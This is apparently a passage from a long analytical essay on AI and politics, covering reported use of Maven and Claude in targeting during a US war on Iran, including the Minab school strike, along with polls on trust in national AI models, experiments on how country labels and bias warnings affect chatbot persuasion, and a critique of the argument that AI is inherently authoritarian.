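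*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, praised "a variety of advanced AI tools" for letting American commanders decide faster than the enemy could react.

Claude's role is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", as Olson (2026) notes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*. The reported use came hours after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Press reports had already linked the model to the American capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

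Accounts differ on what Claude did inside Maven. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Some of the disagreement may come from treating Maven and Claude as one system. Claude's summaries could influence which sites Maven recommends, even if Claude doesn't choose any of them.

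In November, Iran's government accused the US of using Maven and Claude in the war, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026). American newspapers had already been reporting their use for months, so the accusation from a party to the war adds little.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. By early July the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame, although a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Central Command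 had declined to comment on whether AI played a part.

The first detailed explanations attributed the strike to human error. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American databases still listed the site as military. New walls, a separate entrance and a playground had appeared years before the attack. Albergotti, relying on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, concluded that analysts had missed these changes and that an internet search might have prevented the strike. The Los Angeles Times later reported that one analyst had noticed them. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, others missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not share information.

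In September Bloomberg published a fuller account of the Pentagon's internal investigation, citing officials familiar with it. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, lists the failures the investigation identified: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Some retellings have simplified this. The French website Developpez.com used the headline *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, which presents Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike, but its summary describes excessive use of Maven as one of several contributing causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

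The two explanations are compatible. A database that listed a school as a base would have misled an officer working from paper as much as any software that used it. AI may have made the error more dangerous by increasing the number of targets. Reviewers would normally check each site again in the day or two before a strike, and with a thousand sites they would have had less time for each. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators now have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thinks that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

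It is still unclear how much the AI contributed, because nearly all the accounts come from anonymous officials, who may prefer to blame the software or another office. Central Command received the investigation's findings in April, according to Egypt Independent, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November.

Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, which he called "a really terrible thing to happen". He said such a use would not break Anthropic's rules, because a human makes the final decision (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). This fits the company's contract with the Pentagon, which ruled out autonomous lethal weapons. But requiring a human decision does little to protect civilians if the human has only seconds to make it.

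### Company rules and what outsiders can check

Anthropic's public usage policy forbids surveillance without consent, profiling dissidents and designing weapons, but its looser terms for selected American government customers allow lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. What the rules allow therefore depends partly on who the user is. An American officer who used Claude to find targets in Iran did not break them, though an Iranian who used it to find American ships to attack did. Anthropic could defend treating them differently on the grounds that the officer answers to elected leaders and independent courts.

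Other developers have also become more willing to work with armed forces. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes an index published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, which found companies reversing earlier bans on military use. The institute's reviewers ranked Anthropic first among nine companies but criticised its "questionable military engagements".

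Anthropic can apparently see more of what a Chinese police officer types into an ordinary account than of what the Pentagon does with Claude. The court record in Anthropic's lawsuit shows that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, which makes Amodei's answer about Minab plausible. The public knows even less. A Carnegie Endowment podcast criticizes the US government for refusing to disclose even basic facts, such as which AI systems it uses in war and whether they work.

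Company threat reports don't fill this gap because they cover users who break the rules, and agencies with contracts usually follow them. Counting the published cases by country would make China and Iran look like the main users of American models for surveillance, no matter how much American agencies used them. Downloaded models are even harder to monitor. The Chinese researcher who planned attacks on Taiwan's air defences had also connected the software to a model on an internal network, where a ban from Anthropic would have no effect.

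## Whose AI do people distrust?

On average, people outside China distrust Chinese AI more than American AI, but in several Asian countries more people now trust China than the United States to regulate the technology. Pollsters rarely ask people why they distrust a country's AI. Someone who distrusts Chinese models might worry about censorship or stolen data, think the product is poor, or dislike the Chinese government, and most surveys would record the same answer in each case.

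### Trust in a country's models

Public First, a London consultancy, asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI models directly for a report published in June 2026. The countries included eight advanced economies, among them the United States, Japan and Germany, and seven emerging ones, among them India, Nigeria and Vietnam (GZERO Media, 2026). Public First did not poll in China.

In 11 of the 15 countries, more people believed China led in AI than believed the United States did, although American models have held the top score on Epoch AI's index since 2023. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States, according to Futurism. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a "clear majority" for China in each of the 11. That is probably too strong, because *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen,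 2026) gives the share in Canada, Britain and France as at least 40%, which could be the largest group without being a majority.

Believing that China leads did not make people trust its models. Respondents trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese models, with a net score of +22 (the percentage who trust them minus the percentage who distrust them), and American models, with +16. Chinese models came tenth, with −8. The Next Web reports that Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust, which largely cancel out in the net score, so it understates how strongly people feel about them.

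Public First polled in Japan and the United States but not in China, so patriotic answers may have raised the scores for Japanese and American models. But they can't explain the whole gap. If each country counted equally and every American respondent trusted American models, the average score for those models in the other 14 countries would still be +10.

Fairly few non-Americans (19%) distrusted American models outright. If the net trust score of +16 is based on roughly the same people, about 35% trusted American models and nearly half had no firm view.

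Japan's first place suggests that many people were rating the country rather than its models. None of the 20 developers listed in Stanford's count of notable models for 2025 is Japanese, and few people abroad have probably used a Japanese chatbot. National labels can also mislead. The Japanese company Abeja built its model on Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba, so someone who trusts Japanese models and distrusts Chinese ones may trust Abeja's model and distrust Qwen even though their weights are much the same.

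### Two polls of Americans in the same month

In Public First's poll, 51% of Americans said the United States was ahead in AI, 24% said China was, and 25% didn't know. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, found instead that 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% said the United States was. Another 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure.

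Public First's figures include no "about equal" answer, so people who held that view probably had to choose a side or say they didn't know. This may explain some of the extra support for the United States. It can't explain why China's share was 12 points lower, because removing an option can only add to the shares of those that remain. The rest of the difference must come from the wording, the samples or some other part of the survey method. Public First's trust scores could be just as sensitive to such choices, so the ranking of countries is more reliable than the exact numbers.

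In the Pew Research Center survey, Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to think China was more advanced (43% versus 30%). Chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to think so, at 36% each. People may be getting their idea of which country leads more from the news than from the products.

### Trust in a government to regulate AI

For *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trust the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults between 8 January and 26 April 2025. Pew repeated the question in 2026 in a different set of countries. The table gives the median country's share of adults with at least some trust.

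| Survey | Own country | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025, 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| February to June 2026, seven middle-income countries | Not reported | 34% | 35% | 43% |

In 2025 a median of 60% distrusted China on this question and 48% distrusted the United States. Subtracting distrust from trust gives roughly −33 for China and −11 for the United States. That 22-point gap is close to the 24 points in Public First's ratings of models, but both countries score much lower than their models did. People may think better of a country's engineers than of its government. The two surveys were also about a year apart, and ten of the 25 countries in the earlier one were European, compared with four of Public First's 15.

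Trust in the United States to regulate AI coexisted with trust in China in some countries. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, at least half of adults trusted the United States, and more people trusted China than distrusted it. Trust in China was much lower among Americans and Japanese people, at 13% and 7%.

Trusting a government to regulate AI is also different from trusting the models made under it, so answers to this question don't show what people think about a model's political content. The European Union does well on the question but has few leading developers. Someone could trust China to regulate AI effectively because its government is strict, and still expect a Chinese chatbot to lie about Taiwan. Another person could trust Claude or ChatGPT but distrust the United States as a regulator because it regulates too little.

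### Middle-income countries in 2026

Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) introduces the newer survey, which covers 37 countries and finds that concern about AI has grown in some of them. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that China was the most trusted to regulate AI in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

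The difference between 27% in 2025 and 43% in 2026 doesn't measure change, because the 2025 survey included none of those five places. Many of the countries it did include were rich, and China's median would probably have been higher without them. Still, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Miner, 2026) shows that opinion of China has improved while opinion of the United States has worsened. Most of the 36 countries in its survey of 42,151 people now saw China more positively than the United States. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, linked the rising opinion of China in middle-income countries to trust in its regulation of AI.

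Chinese state media reported the result more broadly than the data support. CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) doesn't say in its headline where the finding applies, although its summary says that it covers 12 countries and regions, about a third of those in the full survey. The 43% comes from only seven of them, all middle-income, so it can't represent opinion in Europe, Japan or the United States.

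### Opinions of the country, its leaders and AI

People's trust in a country to regulate AI is closely tied to their general opinion of that country. In all 25 countries surveyed in 2025, people with a favourable view of China were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. The same was true of views of the United States in the 24 countries surveyed outside it. The table gives examples from the Pew Research Center, including some of the largest gaps in trust it found, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

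| Country | Trust in | More trusting group | Less trusting group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | United States | Favourable view of the US: 57% | Unfavourable view: 12% |
| Turkey | China | Favourable view of China: 55% | Unfavourable view: 21% |
| Brazil | United States | More excited than concerned about AI: 58% | More concerned than excited: 30% |
| Mexico | China | More excited than concerned about AI: 56% | More concerned than excited: 32% |
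| Australia | United States | Political right: 53% | Political left: 15% |
| United States | United States | Republicans: 54% | Democrats: 36% |
| Spain | China | Under 35: 54% | 50 and over: 21% |

The split between Republicans and Democrats suggests that many Americans were judging the administration, since both groups live with the same companies and laws. Most of the fieldwork abroad took place in the first months of Donald Trump's second term. In 15 countries, people on the right trusted the United States more than people on the left did, and so did supporters of right-wing populist parties such as Reform UK and the Alternative for Germany. Their trust might fall under a Democratic president, but one survey can't test that.

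Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that Americans in both parties distrust China to oversee AI, but the parties differ much more in their trust in the United States and the European Union.

In 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust the United States, and in 15 they were more likely to trust China. They also tended to trust the European Union and their own government more. Some apparent distrust of foreign states is therefore probably distrust of AI, which would apply to any country that builds it. It may also be that people who generally trust institutions are quicker to welcome a new technology.

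In 19 countries, younger adults trusted China more than older adults did. In several of those countries, older adults were also more likely to be unsure, so the gap partly reflects a lack of opinion. The 2026 survey found a similar age difference in Americans' attitudes to the rivalry. Of those aged 65 and over, 56% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 26% of those under 30.

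### Trust in brands and companies

Americans' trust has risen for some American AI brands and fallen for others, which suggests that nationality is not the main reason for distrust. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures whether people trust a brand to do the right thing. Google's Gemini gained six points of net trust among Americans over a year, while xAI lost 5.5, the largest fall. Seven of the ten leading AI brands lost trust. Elon Musk's politics or Grok's praise of Hitler may have hurt xAI, but the scores don't identify the cause.

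Outside the United States, trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose in nearly every market that Morning Consult tracks. Average net trust was around +50 in Africa, South America and Asia, and almost all the distrust was in rich English-speaking countries. Opinion of the United States was getting worse in much of the world at about the same time, which suggests that many people can trust an American chatbot while thinking less of the country.

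The +50 is also much higher than the +16 that American models received in Public First's poll. The two surveys covered different people, but a familiar product could plausibly score better than a national category. People asked about "American models" may think of Washington or Silicon Valley rather than everyday uses such as getting homework help from Gemini.

According to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), people trust the makers of AI even less than AI itself. Someone with that opinion may object to large corporations having so much power, wherever they are based. This objection is closer to criticism of the American industry's ownership than to criticism of censorship in China's.

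Attitudes to AI in general are mixed too. In surveys cited by Stanford HAI, 59% of people in 2025 said AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, but 52% said these products make them nervous, so at least some people must have held both views. In Public First's poll, Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would improve society, and Nigerians were the most optimistic. A low score for a foreign model is therefore weaker evidence that people distrust it for being foreign in Canada, where many people dislike AI anyway, than it would be in Nigeria.

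### Distrust and use

Distrust often doesn't stop people from using a product. Most of the people who told Public First that they distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They may see no good alternative, or they may distrust a chatbot on some subjects and rely on it for others.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) supports the second explanation. Among people who had seen AI-written answers in search results, 50% said they trusted them. Their reasons included speed, convenience and the amount of information AI can draw on, which all concern usefulness. Many said they verify the answers, especially about health or politics. Such a person might ask DeepSeek to fix a spreadsheet but look elsewhere for the history of Taiwan, and a single trust rating would not capture the difference.

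### Political risk in the questions

Over 75% of the people Public First polled thought it important that their data stay in the country, according to The Next Web. This was the closest Public First came to asking about a state's power over users. Respondents may have been thinking of foreign spies, foreign companies or the loss of business to foreigners.

Keeping data in the country protects people from foreign police but not from their own. Mali's phone surveillance platform, for example, ran inside the country. Chinese providers must report illegal use of their chatbots, so a dissident in Beijing might be safer with a foreign service, while an American official with secrets has good reason to use a domestic one. The sensible choice depends on which government a person wants to keep information from, and trust in one's own government varies widely between countries. In the Pew Research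 Center's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 22% of Greeks.

Foreign influence is not among the main worries that pollsters report. The most common fears in Public First's poll included job losses, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors. GZERO Media reports that slightly more than one in three people named the development of AI as a leading worry for the next five years, putting it ahead of geopolitical rivalries. Morning Consult lists misinformation, lost jobs and data privacy as the leading concerns. Concerns about misinformation and privacy could include state propaganda and spying, but they could equally be about fake celebrity videos and targeted advertising.

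| Survey | What people judge | Does it ask about political risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, June 2026 | Models from a named country | Not in the trust ratings; a separate question on where data is kept comes close |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 and 2026 | A government's ability to regulate AI effectively | No |
| Morning Consult, 2026 | Whether a brand will do the right thing | No |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | AI answers in search results | No, though many people say they check political answers |
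| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | The United States and China in general | Yes, but not about AI |

The last of these surveys asked how well the two countries respect personal freedoms (Pew Research Center, 2026). This question is much more relevant to the charge of authoritarianism than one about regulation. But a person can think that the Chinese government doesn't respect personal freedoms without believing that a downloaded copy of Qwen does any harm.

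Suppose four Germans say they distrust DeepSeek, each for a different reason. The first thinks the Chinese state could read their messages, and the second thinks the company is careless with security. The third tried the app and found it inaccurate, and the fourth avoids every chatbot. Asking whether they also distrust ChatGPT would identify the fourth, and asking about Alibaba's Qwen might identify the second. Asking whether they would use the same DeepSeek model on a German server would separate the first person's worry about surveillance from a worry about censorship, because changing the server would not resolve the latter.

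## Does the national label itself change how people judge a model?

Researchers can test the label's effect by giving everyone the same model, telling each person a randomly chosen country of origin, and comparing how the groups react. If only the label differs, any gap too large to be chance comes from the label. Ratings of real products can't isolate this effect, because Chinese and American models differ in more than nationality. Someone who rates DeepSeek below ChatGPT may be reacting to the subjects DeepSeek avoids rather than to its origin.

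Consumer researchers have studied "made in" labels since the 1960s. They use the term "country-of-origin effect" for the influence of a product's stated origin on how people judge it. The effect tends to be weaker among buyers who know the product well.

### One chatbot with two names

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models...*, tested whether Americans resist arguments from a chatbot they believe is Chinese. In April 2026 they recruited adults through Prolific, an online survey panel, to match the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each person rated their agreement with one of two statements, "Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security" or "Social Media Makes People Stupid". The scale ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, so it had no midpoint option.

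Participants then read about a new AI model, either DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. The descriptions were identical except for the names and nationalities, and both praised the model as a product of national innovation. After rating their trust in the model, participants debated their statement with it for three rounds. They were all in fact talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had each person's starting score and instructions to argue the opposite side.

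The researchers excluded 40 people who could not recall the model's name or country, which left 403. Judging by the number of messages, 181 of them had the American label and 222 the Chinese one. The exclusions make the result more informative, because everyone who remained had noticed the label, but they could also have made the groups slightly less comparable if one label was easier to forget.

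On average, participants moved from 25.4 to 35.8 on a scale where 100 means full agreement with the AI's side. This is about half a step, so the average participant softened their view but didn't abandon it. Some of this movement might have happened without any debate. Everyone started on the side opposed to the AI, so careless answers the second time would tend to land closer to its position, and there was no comparison group that skipped the debate. This affects both labels equally, so it shouldn't distort the comparison between them.

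Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that the Chinese label would make the chatbot less persuasive. The label made no significant difference (*p* = 0.302, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time). It also made no clear difference among people high in collective narcissism, a defensive belief in the greatness of one's own nation. These people changed their views less than others did, whichever country they thought the model came from.

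The transcripts gave similar results. GPT-5.5 scored all 1,209 of the participants' messages without access to the label each writer had seen. Participants' stated positions moved about nine points per round towards the AI's, somewhat more slowly on surveillance than on social media. The label had no detectable effect. Only ten messages disparaged the AI or its origin, four from the American group and six from the Chinese group.

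The label did affect one kind of trust. Before the conversation, participants rated the model labeled Chinese 0.26 standard deviations lower on "human-like trust", which covers whether it seems honest and concerned for its users. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the American-label group would give a higher score than a random member of the Chinese-label group about 57% of the time. Trust in the model's competence was almost exactly the same for both labels.

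### What an equivalence test adds

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that a label has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend an equivalence test to tell these apart. The researcher first chooses a margin, Δ, below which a difference would be too small to matter, and then tests two claims:

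- the true difference is +Δ or more
- the true difference is −Δ or less

If the data contradict both claims, the true difference probably lies between −Δ and +Δ, and the researcher can call the groups equivalent for practical purposes. The test can't show that the difference is exactly zero. Regulators use the same reasoning to decide whether a generic medicine acts enough like the original.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst set the equivalence bound Δ at 0.28 standard deviations, and their test indicated that any effect of the label was smaller than that (*p* = 0.037). They also calculated a Bayes factor of 12, meaning the data were 12 times as probable if the label had no effect as under the alternative hypothesis. That hypothesis allows for large effects, so the Bayes factor is weaker evidence against a small effect.

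The conclusion depends heavily on the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, bases the margin on the smallest effect worth caring about. The Oslo-based team instead used the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect, 0.28 standard deviations. Their figures imply that this is about five points on the 100-point scale, nearly half the average shift. The survey answers therefore rule out a label that halves a chatbot's persuasiveness, but not one that reduces it by a quarter.

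The transcripts reduce the uncertainty somewhat, because movement in people's stated positions was equivalent even with a margin of 0.20. But GPT-5.5 scored that movement, and its scores matched participants' own reports only modestly. The evidence is also weaker for surveillance alone, where the Bayes factor was 3.5, and this gap is important because national origin seems most likely to matter on political topics.

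### Fact-checkers and other labels

A smaller experiment in Singapore did find that the national label had an effect. In *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, Chua and Han (2026) showed 139 people four health posts, two of them false. They then showed each person one of the false posts again, with a warning that either a "U.S.-based AI model" or a "China-based AI model" had marked it as fake. The post's average credibility rating fell from 4.32 to 1.54 on a five-point scale.

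The fall differed between the labels by about 0.32 points, roughly a ninth of the total. Both labels therefore had a large effect, perhaps partly because participants guessed what the researchers wanted. Chua and Han do not state which country's label had the larger effect, although they contrast American openness with Chinese censorship. They report *p* < 0.001 for the difference, but their test statistic and sample size give about 0.003, which is still significant. They recruited partly through participants' own contacts, so the sample may not represent Singapore.

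Chua and Han attribute about half of the difference to how credible people found the fact-checker. But they asked about its credibility after people had rated the post again, so accepting the correction might have led people to call the fact-checker credible, rather than the other way around.

If the Singapore result is right, it may differ from the American one because of the form of the message. The fact-checker gave a verdict without reasons, so people had little to judge it by except its source, whereas GPT-4o gave arguments that participants could assess. A national label may matter more on a one-line warning than in a debate, but the two experiments also differed in country, subject and sample.

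In July 2026, the political scientist Edmund Cheng presented *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*. In one of its three studies, participants evaluate an identical model credited to their own nation, a rival power or an international open-source community. The third label helps to separate national pride from hostility to the rival, since either could explain a preference for the domestic model if there were only two labels. Cheng's summary concludes that people judge AI partly by the geopolitical identity it represents, but it gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The conclusion also concerns how people evaluate a model, which can change without affecting how much the model persuades them.

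### Warnings of political bias

A warning about a model's politics did reduce its influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one of these views with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' consensus and not to invent evidence.

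Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three messages or none. The table shows how much each group's agreement with the mistaken view, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell after the conversation.

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| AI systems may have biases, with no direction named | About the same | None detected |
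| ChatGPT's training data lean towards the party the reader opposes | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Sam Altman's links to that party | 0.86 | 28% |

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given money to both sides, so the researchers could use true facts for everyone. Republicans read about his $200,000 donation to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read about his $1 million donation for Donald Trump's inauguration. Among people who saw no message, 34.4% dropped the mistaken view entirely or adopted the economists' position, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning.

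People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. The warning seems to have made them look for objections, since they showed little sign of dismissing the model or no longer making an effort. Their views still moved almost three-quarters as far as those of people who read no warning.

### Why a warning might work where a national label did not

Both American experiments recruited participants through Prolific and had them talk for three rounds with an OpenAI model instructed to persuade them. The clearest difference is what participants were told about the model beforehand. Those who saw the label "Chinese" had to work out for themselves what a model's origin has to do with whether social media makes people stupid. The partisan warnings specified the direction of the bias, and the conversations were about economic policy, where such a bias could plausibly matter.

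The message that named no direction of bias had no detectable effect, which supports this explanation. Someone who learns only that a source may be biased has no reason to doubt one argument more than another. The extra details about Altman added little to the warning about training data, so the direction of the bias probably mattered more than the politics of the person in charge.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst suggest another reason may be that China feels more distant to Americans than the opposing party does. If hostility were the main cause, the partisan warnings should have worked best on people who most disliked the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between these people and others, which is evidence against hostility as the main cause but doesn't rule it out.

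An older experiment with news posts also found that specific warnings worked better. Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *State Media Tagging Does Not Affect Perceived Tweet Accuracy*, showed 2,555 Americans posts from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. On a four-point scale, false posts scored 1.92 for accuracy with no tag and 1.99 with the tag "China state-affiliated media", a difference that could easily be due to chance. The label "False information" lowered the score to 1.73. But under a third of people correctly recalled the state-media tags, while about half recalled the fact-check labels, so the tags may have failed because they were small and grey. That can't explain the chatbot result, because everyone in that study's final sample remembered the model's country.

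It is also possible that the national label had a modest effect that the study of labels was too small to detect. That study had about 200 people per group, compared with over 500 in DiGiuseppe and Robison's. A 28% reduction in the smaller study would have been about three points, within its five-point margin. The difference between the warning's effect and the label's is therefore less certain than the two papers' titles suggest.

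A better comparison would give two groups different information about the same model before they discussed Taiwan with it. One group could learn only that the model is Chinese, and the other that its developer trained it to follow Beijing's position on Taiwan. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst acknowledge that a national label may have a stronger effect when the model argues for something that would benefit its home country. They also note that GPT-4o was polite throughout and argued in a style familiar to Americans. A real Chinese model that repeated official slogans might make people more suspicious.

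### People can distrust a model and still be persuaded

Surveys show that many people outside China distrust Chinese models, but those models may still influence them. Participants in the chatbot experiment trusted the Chinese model's intentions less but moved about as far towards its position. A person can doubt a speaker's motives and still find an argument convincing, especially on a subject where those motives seem irrelevant.

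People also seem to disregard other facts about a source. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that policy messages shifted readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label naming an AI or a human as the author, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far their views moved.

Noticing a bias may not be enough to resist it either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with models, some of which had a partisan slant, and then formed opinions or allocated public funds. According to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*, about half of those who used a biased model recognised the bias afterwards, but it influenced them as much as it did the rest. This seems to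 conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's result, perhaps because their respondents read the warning before the conversation and could argue back. Their evidence is stronger on this point because they chose at random who received a warning, whereas people who notice a bias unprompted may differ in other ways from those who don't.

These results matter for proposals to make companies disclose which base model a product uses. Disclosure would still help buyers, but a note in a chatbot's menu that it runs on Qwen would probably do little to protect users from a slanted answer about Taiwan. A notice describing the slant might do more.

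Such a notice could also make people reject accurate answers. The partisan warnings made people less willing to accept the economists' consensus from a model instructed to be truthful. Similarly, a warning about DeepSeek's politics might help someone who asks about Tiananmen Square but lead another user to doubt a correct answer about tax. Showing the warning only with answers on the affected subjects might avoid some of this, but none of these experiments tested that.

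All the participants in the chatbot experiments had to talk to the model they were given. Outside a study, someone who distrusts Chinese AI may never open DeepSeek or read its arguments. National labels could therefore have a larger effect on which models people choose than on what they believe after using one. DiGiuseppe and Robison found some evidence of such an effect for political warnings, as people who had read the strongest warning were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

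## Is AI authoritarian in itself, or does that depend on who builds and runs it?

Jürgen Geuter, a technology writer who publishes as "tante", comes close to arguing in his 2026 essay *AI as a Fascist Artifact* that AI is authoritarian by nature. If it were, it would matter little whether a model came from Hangzhou or San Francisco. American AI companies and officials argue almost the reverse, that AI's politics will depend on which countries lead in it, so democracies must lead. Both sides tend to speak of "AI" in general, although ChatGPT, a police camera network and a model stored on someone's laptop have different owners and do different things.

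### Geuter's argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, Geuter's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Some technologies can work only under a particular political order, as the atomic bomb needs a centralised command.
2. The purpose of a system is what it does, whatever its makers say.
3. AI helps armies decide whom to kill, repeats the racism in the pictures it learned from, and lets a small technology elite decide what counts as true.
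4. These effects serve fascism, which also seeks total control and replaces debate with belief in a leader.
5. AI cannot exist in a form that lacks these effects.
6. AI is therefore a fascist artefact, and people should destroy it rather than reform it.

Much of the evidence concerns particular companies and people. flyingpenguin, which disputes the argument, lists Palantir's marketing of its software for "kill decisions" and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's demand to build without regulation. OSnews' *AI as a fascist artifact*, which endorses the essay, quotes a passage that describes AI as a machine for creating "epistemic injustice". Philosophers use this term for wronging people as knowers, for example by refusing to believe them. OSnews adds that AI weakens its users' abilities.

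The fourth premise supports the word "authoritarian" better than "fascist". Communist governments have also controlled what counts as true and demanded belief in a leader, and one OSnews reader complained that equating fascism with totalitarian rule excuses communism. Paxton's definition of fascism also requires a mass party and redemptive violence, which a chatbot can't provide.

Even with the weaker word, the argument depends on the fifth premise. The actions of Palantir and Andreessen are evidence about AI today, but Geuter needs to show what AI must always be. The two ideas he borrows have to support that broader claim.

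### Winner's claim about technology

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, describes two ways in which a technology can be political. One is that people use a design to settle a dispute. In the 1880s the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick installed moulding machines in his Chicago factory to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and a different owner could have chosen others.

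Winner argued that in other cases the technology itself calls for certain political relationships. An atomic bomb is so dangerous that whoever has one needs a strict chain of command. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, point out that Winner meant "practical (rather than logical) necessity", in the way that a car needs wheels. Winner also allowed that a technology may only suit a political arrangement rather than require it, and that the arrangement may be confined to the technology's own operation or extend to the society around it. For example, a nuclear power station needs disciplined staff, but that doesn't establish that a country with nuclear power needs more policing.

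Geuter's conclusion requires the most demanding combination, that AI cannot work unless society as a whole becomes less free. But most of his examples resemble McCormick's machines, in that someone with power chose a design or a customer and someone else could have chosen differently.

Longo and Coeckelbergh raise another difficulty in applying Winner's argument to software. They argue that the politics of social media algorithms are less settled than those of a concrete structure, because companies adjust the algorithms all the time. The same is true of a hosted chatbot such as Grok, so a description of its politics in May 2025 could be wrong by July. A downloaded model is more like a building, since its weights stay the same until someone retrains it.

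### The dispute over the low bridges

Winner's best-known example may be partly wrong. He wrote that Robert Moses, who built many of New York's parks and roads, made about 200 overpasses on Long Island too low for buses, which kept poor and Black people away from Jones Beach. The story came from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Caro had interviewed Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who worked for Moses, and Lee Koppelman, a planner who had measured one bridge at 11 feet above the kerb.

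Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, objects that American parkways generally excluded buses and lorries anyway, to keep the roads pleasant for drivers. People without cars could also cross Long Island by train, or by bus on ordinary roads. If Joerges is right, a rule kept the buses off the parkways and the bridges made little difference.

The historian Thomas Campanella, who had doubts about the story, later compared the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on other parkways of the period. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports that Moses's were substantially lower. Eastbound, they averaged 107.6 inches, or about nine feet, and four were under eight feet. Custom therefore doesn't fully explain the bridges, though their height can't show what Moses was thinking. He would have had a reason to build low even with buses banned, because a later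 government could repeal the ban much more easily than raise the bridges.

None of this affects the bomb example Geuter relies on. But Joerges's objection is a useful check on arguments about AI, since people may blame an object for what a law already does. Chinese law would require DeepSeek to withhold an account of the Tiananmen killings from users in Beijing whichever model it installed.

### Beer's maxim

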